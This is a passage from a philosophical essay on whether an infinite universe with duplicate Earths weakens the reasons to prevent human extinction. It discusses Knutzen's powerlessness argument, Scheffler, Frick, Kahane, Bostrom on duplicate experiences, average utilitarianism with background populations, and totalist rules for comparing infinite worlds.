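The first premise rests on the physical case for duplicates, but Knutzen needs only some histories that match ours closely, not exactly, up to the moment of a choice and then diverge. For example, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, and the First World War followed. In another region, someone almost exactly like Princip doesn't shoot, and there is no war.

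Not every imaginable act happens somewhere, because character limits what people will do. There may be things that no duplicate of Princip would choose. Knutzen therefore restricts the claim to options that are "live" for the agent. The restriction hardly matters for extinction, because chance alone can destroy or spare an Earth. For example, an asteroid may have some probability of hitting and some of missing.

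One could also object that there might be gaps between the histories that occur. Perhaps the history most similar to ours is one in which the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago, never happened. Then no one in any other history would resemble Princip. Knutzen replies that some mechanism would have to prevent matter from falling into nearly identical arrangements, and that we have no reason to believe in one. His argument also doesn't require every possible history to occur, because we would still have no power over the overall pattern if only 95% of them did.

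The restriction to *finite* histories is more open to challenge. Knutzen mentions Eric Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes's argument that, on certain assumptions, almost everything we do eventually causes almost everything, in some future galaxy. If so, each act has infinitely many effects, and infinitely many changes could in principle alter a frequency. Knutzen finds this hard to believe if the universe is heading for heat death, a final state in which nothing more can happen. Even if the claim were true, it would be a poor defence of our ordinary reasons. Lifting a finger and fighting for democracy would both lead to countless distant goods and evils, and nobody could tell which act led to better results.

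The first premise is plausible if space is infinite and matter fills it the way most cosmologists suppose, but the other two are harder to accept together.

### Types, tokens and a million Earths

"Which histories are actual" can mean which *types* of history occur, or which *token* histories occur, each in its own region. If every type occurs anyway, our choices don't affect which types occur, but they do affect which tokens occur. The history of this region will be long if we avoid extinction and short if we don't.

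The powerlessness hypothesis is therefore true of types but false of tokens. For the argument to work, the third premise must also be about types, so that an act changes the value of the world only if it changes which types of history occur, or how often. When there is only one history, nobody has to choose between the two readings, because replacing the token with a different one also changes which type occurs. This may be why the third premise sounds so obvious.

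Suppose the universe contains a million Earths, and humanity will survive on 600,000 of the others whatever we do. Then it survives on 600,000 Earths if we die out and 600,001 if we don't. Survival and extinction both happen somewhere in either case, so we can't affect which types of history occur. Yet our survival plainly adds value to this universe. On the lower estimate by Greaves and MacAskill, it adds a quadrillion lives. How good the world is therefore depends on more than which types of history occur.

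That leaves frequency, the fraction of Earths that survive. In the finite example, our survival raises it from 0.6 to 0.600001. With a trillion Earths, our survival would raise it by one part in a trillion. With infinitely many, the frequency is a limit taken over larger and larger spheres. One Earth doesn't change the limit, so the frequency is 0.6 whether or not we survive.

But the quadrillion people exist only if we survive. If we do, every sphere that includes our region contains one more surviving Earth, however large the sphere is. The frequency is the same either way because it is a kind of average, and a finite number of members can't change the average of an infinite population. Rescuing a billion billion doomed Earths would also leave the frequency at exactly 0.6. If frequencies determine how good the world is, rescuing all of those Earths would do no more good than rescuing none.

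An average utilitarian might accept this, since she already judges a world by its average. A totalist has no reason to, because she cares that people live good lives, and more people do. Knobe and colleagues make a similar point about a donor who wants there to be more goldfinches. If there are already infinitely many goldfinches, her money can't increase their number. She can still ask whether she ever cared about the total, or whether it would be enough to add some goldfinches without taking any away.

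Knutzen's definitions allow both readings. He defines the moral quality of the world as its "evaluative profile", meaning all the states of affairs that are relevant to how good the world is. Ayumi's getting help is surely one of these. Knutzen says you make a difference to the profile if it would have been different had you acted differently, so on this definition helping Ayumi makes a difference. But he also describes the profile as the "global pattern of value", which one act of help doesn't change, and his conclusion follows only from this second description.

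His point about physical laws doesn't close the gap either. The physics of a fair coin explains why about half of a million tosses land heads, and each toss still adds to the count. In the universe with a million Earths, laws could explain equally well why about 60% survive, without making any Earth's survival worthless. (All of this counts only what our choices cause. If they are also evidence of what our duplicates choose, the frequency itself may be at stake.)

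### A drop in the ocean?

A person fed by a gift to famine relief is just as well fed when millions of others are starving as she would be if nobody else were hungry. People sometimes refuse to give because their gift would barely reduce the total number of starving people, but it is a mistake to measure a gift by the share of the problem it removes.

Knutzen's argument resembles the reluctant donor's, with infinitely many people in place of millions, but the donor's mistake is to treat a small quantity as zero. A drop does raise the level of the ocean, by an amount too small to notice. In an infinite universe, the change in frequency really is zero, and so is the change in the number of surviving Earths, if infinity plus one is still infinity. Knutzen can therefore say that there was no small improvement for him to overlook.

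He can also ask us to imagine someone outside the universe who reads two complete lists of Earths and their histories. One list describes the universe in which we survive and the other the universe in which we die out, but neither list marks which Earth is ours. If there are a million Earths, she can count the Earths where humanity survives and see that one list is better. Counting doesn't work if there are infinitely many, and she can even pair every Earth on the first list with an Earth on the second that has exactly the same history, with none left over on either list.

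She numbers the histories that are just like our long one. The second list has numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first list has all of these plus ours. She pairs our history with number 1 on the second list, number 1 on the first list with number 2 on the second, and so on without ever running out. She does the same in reverse for the short history we would otherwise have had. As far as she can tell, the two universes contain the same lives in the same proportions and differ only in which Earth has which history. This is a good way to understand the claim that our choices merely locate us.

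This is a serious reply, but her matching pairs us with different people on other Earths. If we survive, some people will live here who otherwise never would have, and they don't benefit from somebody on another Earth having a life just like theirs. If we instead compare how each Earth fares when we survive with how that same Earth fares when we don't, our survival makes one Earth better off and none worse off.

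Two attractive principles now conflict. The first is that a world is no better if it has the same lives in a different arrangement. The second is that a world is better if things go better somewhere and worse nowhere. These principles never conflict in a finite universe, because rearranging a finite list of lives can't produce an extra survivor. In an infinite universe, we have to give up or limit at least one of them. We can rely on Knutzen's conclusion only if we keep the first at the expense of the second, and he gives no argument for doing so.

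The second principle doesn't favour our own location either. Knutzen says that our history has no special importance from the point of view of the universe, and infers that we have no special reason to care what happens here. But an impartial person can think that our survival matters as much as that of any other Earth, and still focus on ours because it is the one we can do something about. Similarly, a doctor treats the patients on her ward because she can reach them, and she needn't think that they matter more than patients in other hospitals.

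Knutzen could answer that an ordinary doctor improves the overall total, whereas an infinite universe has no total to improve. That is true, so an impartial person has to begin with the individuals who gain rather than with the total. This changes some versions of consequentialism, but it is a smaller change than adopting a view from here, because someone in a distant galaxy could recognise the same reason for us to survive.

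### Why better arithmetic would not satisfy Knutzen

Knutzen's problem sounds similar to infinitarian paralysis, and an infinite universe can raise both at once. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, traces paralysis to ordinary arithmetic with infinite numbers, in which adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves an infinite quantity unchanged. Knutzen's problem comes from the variety of histories rather than the size of the sum.

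Each problem can arise without the other. Suppose there were an endless row of planets whose inhabitants were all happy and certain to survive, except on ours, where survival was in doubt. The total value would be infinite whatever we did, so the problem about sums would arise. But our extinction would be unlike anything that happened elsewhere, so our choices would still affect which types of history occur. A universe could also contain every possible outcome but have a finite total value. Many-worlds quantum mechanics might be like this if we multiply the value of each branch by its weight, since the weights add up to one. The sum is then well defined, but one can still ask what our choices change if every outcome is real.

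For this reason Knutzen thinks that a sound way of comparing infinite worlds wouldn't answer him. He grants, for the sake of argument, that one exists. He accepts that the repairs to totalism that Tarsney and Wilkinson defend, which let us ignore whatever we can't affect, may coherently rank our survival above our extinction. He also considers the principle that an act is better if it benefits someone and harms nobody, which gives the right answer about Ayumi. In his view, both approaches can give the right verdict without explaining why someone who cares only about value in the universe as a whole should care how long humanity lasts in the particular history where she finds herself.

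This concession weakens Knutzen's position more than he acknowledges. The principle about benefiting someone and harming nobody can rank whole worlds as well as acts. Applied to worlds, it implies that a universe in which Ayumi gets help is better than an otherwise identical one in which she doesn't. Anyone who accepts that ranking of worlds as true accepts that helping her improves the world as a whole. Knutzen can't accept this and also hold that if you refuse to help, "you make nothing worse globally".

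He could say that such rules are only devices for choosing between acts, and don't measure how good the world is. This reply has some force, because philosophers often support the rules by pointing out that they give sensible advice where ordinary sums give none. But then he needs another account of what makes one infinite world better than another, and a reason to believe it. He says he is agnostic about how to add up value in infinite worlds. Yet the claim that if the pattern of histories is fixed, so is the moral quality of the world, is itself a view about how value adds up, and the million Earths example casts doubt on it.

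Even if Knutzen is right, the practical effect on efforts to prevent extinction is small. His restricted principle can cover the whole region we can affect, which is where all the future lives in the expected-value argument would be lived. A longtermist who accepted it could fund the same work on pandemics and asteroids, but could claim only that the work makes that region better, not the universe as a whole.

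## Which reasons to prevent extinction require humanity to be unique

Duplicates of Earth undermine some reasons to prevent human extinction but not others. A philosopher who wants the universe to contain intelligent life has a reason to prevent nuclear war, but if there are infinitely many duplicates of Earth, the universe will contain intelligent life whether or not the war happens. A grandmother who wants her grandchildren to grow up still has a reason to prevent the war, because no child on another planet is her grandchild. She has this reason even if Knutzen is right that nothing we do improves the universe as a whole.

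### Four kinds of concern

Knobe and colleagues sort concerns into four kinds. Some are essentially about oneself. A woman who wants to go jogging wants to jog herself, and infinitely many women exactly like her jogging elsewhere wouldn't satisfy that desire. Other concerns are about particular people or things. A father who sees his daughter crying runs to comfort her, and he won't think this is pointless even if infinitely many identical girls are crying elsewhere.

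People can also care about a total quantity, such as the amount of happiness in the universe. Infinite totals would cause problems for this concern even if no two planets were alike. Finally, people sometimes care that a thing is unique. For example, a scientist may be proud to be the only person who ever had a certain insight, but in an infinite universe she is not the only one.

People may fear extinction because they fear for their own lives, or for the people and institutions they know. Duplicates elsewhere in the universe make no difference to these fears. People may also fear that after our extinction the universe would contain nothing even remotely like the human race. Knobe and colleagues say that this last fear rests on a false belief. They think most people's concern is a mixture of these fears, so they leave open how much our overall attitude to extinction should change.

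We have to ask whether each reason for preventing extinction is based on the value of a type or of a particular token. Often we can't tell until we imagine a case where the token is lost but the type still exists.

### The Mona Lisa and the last herd

Suppose a machine makes an atom-for-atom copy of the Mona Lisa, and then the original burns. Someone who values only how the picture looks has lost nothing, because she values the type, which the copy preserves. Many people would still feel a loss, because they value the original partly for its history, and Leonardo never touched the copy.

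In an infinite universe, duplicate Leonardos in duplicate Italys painted some of the other Mona Lisas, so those paintings have the right kind of history. If the machine's copy was inadequate only because no great artist made it, these paintings should be adequate replacements. Someone who would still mourn the loss of the one in the Louvre cares about that particular object.

Collectors also value rarity. Knobe and colleagues ask whether a painting has to be the only one of its kind in the universe, or whether it is enough that there is no other within 10^100 parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). On Tegmark's estimate, even the nearest duplicate of a single person is much farther away than that. So a collector who wants to own the only copy that anyone here will ever see can still be proud of owning it.

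Their other example is an environmentalist who wants to save a herd because it is the last of its species. If thousands more of these animals turned up on another continent, she would worry less about this herd, although each animal's life would matter as much as before. So her special concern is for the type. Yet an identical herd in a galaxy nobody can reach might give her little comfort. If a species is a lineage, defined by descent from common ancestors, those animals don't belong to the same species. They also can't repopulate the grassland here, and nobody here can watch them.

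That last consideration matters less for human extinction. A painting or a herd beyond our reach is no use to the people left here, but if humanity dies out, no people will be left here. Someone who values humanity purely as a type therefore has less reason than the collector to insist on a *nearby* example. She might still think it a pity for our part of the universe to stay empty.

### Scheffler and the chain of generations

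The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we have reasons to care about the future besides the wish to do good. His summary in the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015) lists reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity. Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's book on the same theme, reports that he thinks the broadly utilitarian account wrongly suggests that our reasons to care about future people are all moral duties, and that we usually act on them out of sympathy.

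Reasons of interest arise because much of what we do now would lose its point if nobody came after us. If a doctor starts work on a cancer treatment that will take eighty years to develop, and humanity dies out in fifty, she will have worked for nothing. Patients on a duplicate Earth can't use her results, so for her purposes they are no substitute for patients here. Reciprocity also requires a connection, because we and our successors depend on each other in ways that we and our duplicates never can. And if loving humanity is like loving a person, it is love for a particular thing, a token, and a duplicate can't replace it, just as an identical twin can't replace a man's dead wife.

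It is harder to say whether reasons of value require humanity to be unique. Part of valuing a thing is wanting it to last, so someone who loves string quartets wants people to go on playing them. If she cares only that somebody plays them somewhere, duplicates of humanity would be enough. But she may care about the tradition she belongs to, with its own teachers and pupils, and that tradition would end if we went extinct, even if our duplicates survived.

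Scheffler's general statement of his view suggests that his reasons concern tokens. In a passage that Crocker (2021) quotes, Scheffler says that people who care about humanity's survival want an unbroken line of generations, each causing the next. Crocker argues that we would and should care about future people for Scheffler's reasons even if our causal connection to them were very strange. Suppose that humans die out, and a thousand years later a machine raises children from frozen embryos and teaches them our history. It seems natural to care about these children as successors, and the doctor could hope that they would use her treatment. But she can't hope that people on a duplicate Earth will use it, because they have no causal link to her work. So one can accept Crocker's point about strange causal connections without counting duplicates as successors.

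The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that our main reasons to keep the species going are partial, meaning that they come from the attachments and projects of particular people. The people he has in mind are the last few generations before extinction. If he and Scheffler are right, most of our reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on humanity being unique.

But these reasons probably can't replace the expected-value argument. The doctor needs successors for a century or two, and it's hard to see how her interests, or anyone's love of humanity, would make losing a billion years a thousand times worse than losing a million. Handfield even expects the impartial reasons, which don't depend on anyone's attachments, to favour ending the species eventually.

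### Frick and the value of humanity itself

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts two explanations of why extinction would be so terrible. One appeals to the number of flourishing lives that would never exist. The other treats humanity as an existing thing of value that we ought to conserve. He cites Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) as an example of the second. Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it leads to. A great work of art or a species may also have final value.

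It's not obvious whether duplicates weaken this argument. If the final value lies in humanity existing at all, our extinction wouldn't remove it, because humanity will exist elsewhere whatever we do. But if this particular humanity has final value, our extinction destroys something that no duplicate can restore. The idea of conserving favours the second view. Someone who wants to conserve an old church won't agree to its demolition just because an equally good one stands in the next county.

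Frick illustrates what he means by humanity with a case in which human beings go on existing, but each generation starts from scratch, unaware of any before it. In this case, he says, the species survives, "but a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’* that humanity in this sense almost seems like a corporate entity, something independent of its parts.

So Frick values what human beings hand down as well as their presence. That doesn't settle whether he values the type or the token, because people on duplicate Earths hand things down too. The comparison with a corporate entity helps a little. A university that closes hasn't survived just because an identical one is open abroad, but most of us would think the world loses more when the only university of its kind closes than when one of many does. Similarly, someone who values humanity in this way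 can say that extinction would permanently destroy something of final value, but that the loss might be less bad for the universe if there were others like it.

### Kahane on being alone

Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, distinguishes a thing's value from its significance. Pain is bad because of how it feels, and it is just as bad in a large universe as in a small one. Significance is how much attention a thing deserves given everything else of value in view. A stain on your suit is a small misfortune, but it deserves no attention while you are witnessing a terrible tragedy.

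*Cosmic* significance is the attention something deserves when we consider everything. Kahane rejects the common view that the size of the universe makes us insignificant, because nearly all of it is empty and an empty galaxy takes no attention away from us. If there is no life elsewhere, only life on Earth has value, and our extinction might end all value. If there is life elsewhere, he expects a great deal of it, in which case our extinction "would no longer matter as much". The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anybody out there* (2016) draws the same contrast and calls our disappearance from a crowded universe "no more than a sad footnote".

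Kahane's argument requires us to be alone, which is a stronger condition than being unique. If there were ten thousand other civilisations, none remotely like ours, human history would be unique but our significance would be slight. He says that if we are alone, it matters greatly that beings like us exist, but not especially that they are human. Others as good or better could have evolved in our place, but now that we are here, we are hard to replace if life is rare.

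Kahane's account of value doesn't imply that extinction would be a minor matter if the universe is full of life. He writes that if you lie in agony among row after row of other sufferers, your pain disappears into the multitude. But it hurts just as much as it would if you were alone, and in the same way, life elsewhere doesn't reduce what each human life is worth in itself.

The existence of other intelligent life would, however, reduce any extra value we have from being rare. Kahane thinks a thing's value can depend partly on its surroundings. A broken antique statue is worth more if few others like it survive, and more still if it is the only one. He believes being alone would significantly raise our value in this way, though he doesn't say by how much. He says this adds urgency *on top of* whatever other reasons we have to stay around, so those reasons would remain if we turned out to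 have neighbours.

### One experience or two?

All this assumes that a duplicate of you has experiences of her own. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether that is true. Suppose that two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. According to the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences, which feel exactly alike. According to Unification, there is a single experience that happens to have two brains underlying it. (Whether there are two *people* is a separate question, which he sets aside.)

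If Unification is true and every possible human life occurs elsewhere, then extinction removes no experience from the universe, because living those lives here too would add no new experience. A utilitarian who cares only about experiences would then have no reason to prevent extinction. Unification requires only matching brains, which are much more likely to occur than matching planets, so it could have this result even in a finite universe too small to contain a second human history.

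Bostrom rejects Unification, partly because of what it implies about pain. If the view were true, it would be harmless to copy a brain in agony, or to torture someone if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe, nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. The view also makes your consciousness depend on remote events in a peculiar way. Your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state found nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a state that had already occurred in another galaxy.

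Bostrom's argument from evidence is harder for a defender of Unification to dismiss. She could accept all of the consequences above, and might say that the harmlessness of extinction is what she has been arguing for. But Unification also undermines measurement. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some astronomers mistakenly read 3.1 instead. If there is one such mistake for every million correct readings, then under Duplication the experience of reading 2.7 is a million times more common than that of reading 3.1, so someone who reads 2.7 has good evidence that the true figure is 2.7. Under Unification, each exact experience exists only once, however many brains have it. Experiences of reading 3.1 would then be about as common as experiences of reading 2.7 whatever the true temperature,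 and we could learn nothing from any measurement.

This undercuts the case for complacency about extinction. Our reasons to believe the universe is infinite come from measurements, including measurements of that same radiation. If someone adopts Unification because she thinks all our experiences already exist elsewhere, she loses her grounds for thinking so, unless she can find another account of evidence.

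Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification Bostrom found. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. A surgeon swaps one small piece of each for the matching piece of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed ends. If you were one of the brains, no single swap would move you, yet you would finish at the other end. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that there were two streams of experience throughout, one at each end, whether we say the brains changed places or only exchanged their matter.

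Bostrom also considers when one mind becomes two. Suppose a conscious program is running on a computer, and an engineer splits every wire and component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. The same currents flow as before, but each half could now behave differently from the other if somebody changed its inputs. Bostrom thinks this independence turns one mind into two. Duplicates in distant parts of space are clearly independent in this way, because what happens to one doesn't affect the others.

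### The value of variety

Someone can accept that two identical lives contain two sets of experiences and still deny that they are worth twice as much as one. A second copy of a life may add less value to the universe than a different life would, just as a second copy of a book adds less to a library than a book it doesn't have.

Suppose that each further copy of a life adds half as much value as the one before. The first adds 1, the next 1/2, then 1/4, and the total never exceeds 2, however many copies there are. If ten copies of our history already exist, ours adds less than a thousandth of the value it would add if it were the only one. If infinitely many exist, ours adds nothing, so no value would be lost if we went extinct.

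But the same rule applies to misery, so it implies that torturing someone would hardly matter if ten of her duplicates had already suffered in the same way. The same consequence counted against Unification, and it's no more believable here, because she would suffer as much as the others did.

It makes more sense to value variety in things valued for their pattern, such as symphonies and proofs. If mathematicians on another planet have already proved a theorem, proving it here adds little to what has been achieved in the universe, although the mathematician who proves it here enjoys it just as much. On this view, duplicates of humanity would reduce the loss of such achievements from extinction, but not the other losses.

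Alien civilisations that differ from us don't reduce even that part. Ten thousand of them would greatly reduce our significance in Kahane's sense, but if none ever wrote anything like a string quartet, human music would add as much variety as it would in an otherwise empty universe.

### When the value of new people depends on everyone else

For average utilitarians, the existence of others matters whether or not they resemble us. Let the background population contain N people with average welfare z, and suppose that our survival would add n people with average welfare x. Leaving aside the people alive now, the average is z if we die out and (Nz + nx)/(N + n) if we survive. The difference is

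n(x − z)/(N + n).

If N is much larger than n, the denominator is nearly N, and the difference is close to n(x − z)/N. Doubling the number of future people then doubles the effect. This is why, as Tarsney and Thomas prove, average utilitarians with a large enough background in effect add up each new person's welfare minus z. Critical-level utilitarianism works the same way, and here the critical level is z, the average welfare of the background.

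Suppose the background contains a trillion people at average welfare 5, and our survival would add a billion people at welfare 7. Survival raises the average from 5 to about 5.002, so extinction would be bad. If the added billion would live at welfare 3, survival lowers the average to about 4.998, and extinction would be good. With ten billion people instead of one billion, both effects are about ten times as large.

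Welfare 3 is above zero, so the people in the second case would have lives worth living. A total utilitarian would count their existence as a gain of three billion units regardless of the background population. An average utilitarian would count it as a gain only if it raised the average, as it would if the trillion strangers lived at 2 instead of 5.

Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other views. Variable-value views hold that extra lives add value, but less and less as the population grows. With a large background population, these views behave just as average utilitarianism does. Many egalitarian views, which subtract value for inequality, come to resemble prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare but gives more weight to the badly off.

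To see how much difference the background could make in practice, they consider a case with ten billion people alive now at welfare 1, 10^17 possible future people at welfare 2, and a 50% chance of catastrophe. They calculate how much present welfare an average utilitarian would give up to cut that chance by one in a billion. With no background, she would give up 0.0000002%. With 10^13 background lives at average welfare 0, she would give up 0.0004%. With 10^20, she would give up 2%, about as much as someone who added up welfare instead of averaging it.

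The true background could well be that large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate, very conservatively, that 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10^20 vertebrates over the last 500 million years. They calculate that the universe is at least 150 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations arise in many places, at least 99% of them should be in the background.

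They can't estimate z with any confidence. If the background consists mostly of small animals that die young, its average welfare is probably near zero and may be negative. Almost any decent human future would then raise the average. If z were −2, even a human future averaging −1 would raise it, so an average utilitarian would have to regret the extinction of people whose lives were worse than nothing. If the background consists mostly of advanced civilisations, z could be anything.

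Duplicates matter here in a way they don't for a total utilitarian. If nearly everyone in the background lived in a long-lived civilisation much like the one ours would become, x would be close to z, and our survival would make almost no difference to the average, however happy our descendants were. In an infinite universe, the background would be infinite, and we would first have to define its average welfare.

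### Should distant strangers decide?

Parfit objected that average utilitarianism wrongly makes research on ancient Egypt relevant to whether we should have children, because if the ancient Egyptians were very happy, they raise the average that our children would have to beat. The objection applies with more force to aliens, who may vastly outnumber the Egyptians and about whom we know nothing. It seems absurd that whether a billion people with good lives make the world better or worse should depend on how happy aliens are in another galaxy.

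Average utilitarianism can also favor adding miserable people over people whose lives are worth living, when one group must be added. With the same trillion background people at welfare 5, adding a billion people at welfare 3 lowers the average by about 0.002, whereas adding a hundred million people at welfare −10 lowers it by only about 0.0015. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Strong Sadistic Addition. When the background average is zero, average utilitarianism instead implies that adding a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than adding a smaller one whose lives are wonderful.

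Other people could even exploit her. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can exchange messages but not travel between the galaxies. The Andromedans create astronomical numbers of small animals with bland lives, bringing the background average close to zero, and send proof. The Milky Way's average utilitarians then have to act almost exactly like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this counts heavily against the view, since nearly everybody is open to some kind of exploitation.

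An average utilitarian could try to restrict the average to people in her own causal future. Tarsney and Thomas reply that she would then be giving up the ideal of making the world better, because she would sometimes have to make the world as a whole worse to raise the average within her causal future.

They also show that two people who follow this rule can defeat each other's aims. Ann first chooses whether to create one person at welfare 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at welfare −1, who will live afterwards. Ben then chooses whether to create three people at welfare 5 or one at welfare 6. If Ann picks the person at 0, Ben ignores that life because it is in his past, and he creates the one person at 6. The average for Ann is then 3. If she picks the person at −1, Ben counts that life and does better by creating the three at 5, for an average of 3.5. So Ann picks the person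 at −1. Yet both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

The restriction also doesn't remove the background completely. Tarsney and Thomas point out that most of our choices will hardly affect the number or welfare of wild animals over the next century. They put that number at a trillion mammals or more, which is tiny compared with 10^17 future people. An average utilitarian who counted only those animals as background would still want to prevent extinction if future people's lives would be better than the animals' lives, but she would care very little whether the future held 10^17 people or a thousand times as many.

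## Comparing outcomes when the universe holds infinite value

If the background population is infinite, its value no longer cancels out when we compare our survival with our extinction, because infinity minus infinity has no definite answer. For example, if we remove infinitely many numbers from the infinite list 1, 2, 3 and so on, we could be left with seven numbers, by removing every number above seven, or with infinitely many, by removing only the even numbers.

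### The argument for paralysis

Bostrom calls a world "canonically infinite" if it contains infinitely many good things and infinitely many bad ones, each at least as large as some fixed minimum. Without a minimum, the total could be finite, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1. The good things could be happy lives, virtuous acts or whole societies. His argument for infinitarian paralysis has five premises.

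1. The universe is canonically infinite.
2. The value of the universe is the sum of the values of its parts.
3. Whatever we do, we add or remove only a finite amount of value.
4. Adding a finite amount to an infinite sum, or removing it, leaves the sum unchanged.
5. One act is better than another only if it makes the universe more valuable.

It follows that no act is better than any other.

Premise 4 comes from the standard arithmetic of infinite sizes, which uses the same kind of pairing as the two lists of Earths. If ten newcomers join an endless row of happy people, we can pair them with the first ten people in the old row, then pair each original person with the one ten places further along. Nobody is left over, so the new row counts as no larger than the old one, and the same would be true if a quadrillion people joined.

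Bostrom thinks we should reject any theory that implies causing a famine is no worse than ending world hunger. But many theories face this problem, including average utilitarianism and views that give priority to the badly off. Even someone who treats total well-being as just one consideration among several can no longer use it to compare acts. Being unsure whether the universe is canonically infinite doesn't avoid the problem, because even a 1% chance that it is makes the expected value of every act infinite or undefined.

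A common reply to Pascal's wager doesn't work here either. Someone offered a tiny chance of eternal happiness in heaven can reply that she doesn't want heaven infinitely more than anything else. A utilitarian can't say the same about the universe, because she believes its value is the sum of the value of its parts, and infinitely many good lives add up to infinite value regardless of what she wants.

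The philosopher Quentin Smith accepted the conclusion. *Two Challenges to Moral Nihilism* (Almeida 2010) sets out Smith's reasoning, which starts from the unusual view that everything has value, even empty space. In *Moral realism and infinite spacetime imply moral nihilism*, Smith inferred that his being alive was worth less than his being dead. His life could contribute only finitely many units of value, whereas the particles of his body would contribute at least one unit at every moment for ever. Smith thought our lives seem meaningful to us only because evolution favoured creatures with that illusion.

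Almeida points out that ordinary utilitarian premises lead to a similar nihilism, and he tries to derive a contradiction from it. He imagines infinitely many walls, each of some value, on a two-mile stretch of road, where they fit because each is thinner than the one before. A bulldozer levels them all in a finite time. Almeida argues that if knocking down one wall never makes the world worse, then the world is no worse at the end, even though everything of value in it is gone.

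This doesn't refute Smith. The chain of "equally good" comparisons reaches only worlds in which finitely many walls have fallen and infinitely many still stand, so it never reaches the empty road. Smith can consistently say that each demolition makes the world neither better nor worse and that losing every wall is a disaster, however odd that sounds.

Tarsney and Wilkinson have a simpler reason to reject the argument. Suppose two worlds contain the same infinite population, and everyone has welfare 1 in the first and welfare 2 in the second. Both totals are infinite, so the argument implies that the worlds are equally good, yet everyone is better off in the second. If the second world is better, then a world can be better without having a larger total, and premise 5 is false when we measure the value of the universe by its total.

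### Adding up the differences

Tarsney and Wilkinson compare outcomes one location at a time. A location is anything that can carry value, such as a person or a region of space and time. For each location, subtract its value in one outcome from its value in the other, counting a location that doesn't exist as zero. Then add up the differences. According to the principle they call Sum of Differences, outcome *i* is better than outcome *j* if

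Σ (V_i(l) − V_j(l)) > 0,

where V_i(l) is the value at location *l* in outcome *i*. The sum must come out positive, or grow without limit, in whatever order we add the terms. If it is zero, the outcomes are equally good.

Suppose the universe contains infinitely many locations that we can't affect, each with value 1, and three that we can reach. The three will have value 2 if we survive and will be empty if we don't.

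| | Reachable locations | All other locations |
|---|---|---|
| We survive | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, … |
| We die out | empty, empty, empty | 1, 1, 1, … |
| Difference | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, … |

The differences add up to 6, so survival is better. The sum would be the same if only the three reachable locations existed.

In practice we can only change the *probability* of survival, so Tarsney and Wilkinson need a second principle, Sum of Value-Probability Differences. For each value that each location might have, we multiply the value by how much more probable it is at that location under the first option than under the second. The first option is better if these products add up to more than zero, whatever order we add them in.

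Suppose an act raises our chance of survival from 50% to 51%. Each reachable location is then one percentage point more likely to have value 2, so it contributes 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, and the three together contribute 0.06. Every other location has value 1 whichever option we choose, so it contributes nothing. If we replace the three locations with a quadrillion good lives and the one percentage point with one in a million, we get a billion lives, as in the original expected-value argument.

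The second principle lets us ignore a location if our act doesn't change the *probabilities* of what happens there, even if it changes what actually happens. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a distant planet flourishes, and your choice determines whether it flourishes on heads or on tails. You may well change the planet's fate, but it has a 50% chance of flourishing either way, so it contributes nothing to the sum.

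Tarsney and Wilkinson report that almost every proposal for extending totalism to infinite worlds implies Sum of Differences. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* argues for judging an infinite world by its average welfare across space and time, which gives a different result because no finite change, including our extinction, can alter that average. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, compares averaging to putting a dark filter on a camera in dazzling light. We can then tell a world of 2s from a world of 1s, but not a world of 1s from one in which a single 1 has become 0.

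### How much of the future can we predictably affect?

The calculation gives 0.06 only if we change the probabilities at finitely many locations. Physics gives some support for this assumption. No signal travels faster than light, and the universe seems to be heading for heat death, after which life as we know it is impossible. David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue from such physical limits that the value we can influence is finite. They accept a very small probability that the physics is wrong, but say that any infinite value would then be conditional on that error and may be irrelevant to our decisions. Their claim is plausible if we have no idea which acts would lead to the infinite value, but less plausible if human survival would make infinite value more likely.

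Tarsney and Wilkinson's paper, whose published version appears in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, refers to an "affectable" part of the universe. *Eternal futures and finite agency*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this term, questioning how anyone can affect the future if past, present and future are all equally real, a view known as eternalism. But Sum of Differences compares two possible histories, so it requires only that the future would have been different if we had chosen differently, which an eternalist can accept.

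A more serious worry comes from what may happen after heat death. On some versions of the standard cosmological model, random fluctuations continue for ever and, at extremely long intervals, assemble a conscious brain (which physicists call a Boltzmann brain), a civilisation or even a galaxy. Given infinite time, infinitely many of these brains would appear, and our actions could change which ones, because even slight changes in gravity or electric fields alter the fluctuations.

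Tarsney and Wilkinson reply that we have no evidence that any particular Boltzmann brain is more likely to appear if we choose one act over another. Each location where one might appear has the same probabilities whatever we do, like the planet whose fate depends on a coin, so we can leave all these locations out of the comparison. They add that we may have reason to reject versions of the model with infinitely many Boltzmann brains. A brain that formed by chance would have unreliable memories and measurements, so a theory that implies most observers are like this undermines its own evidence.

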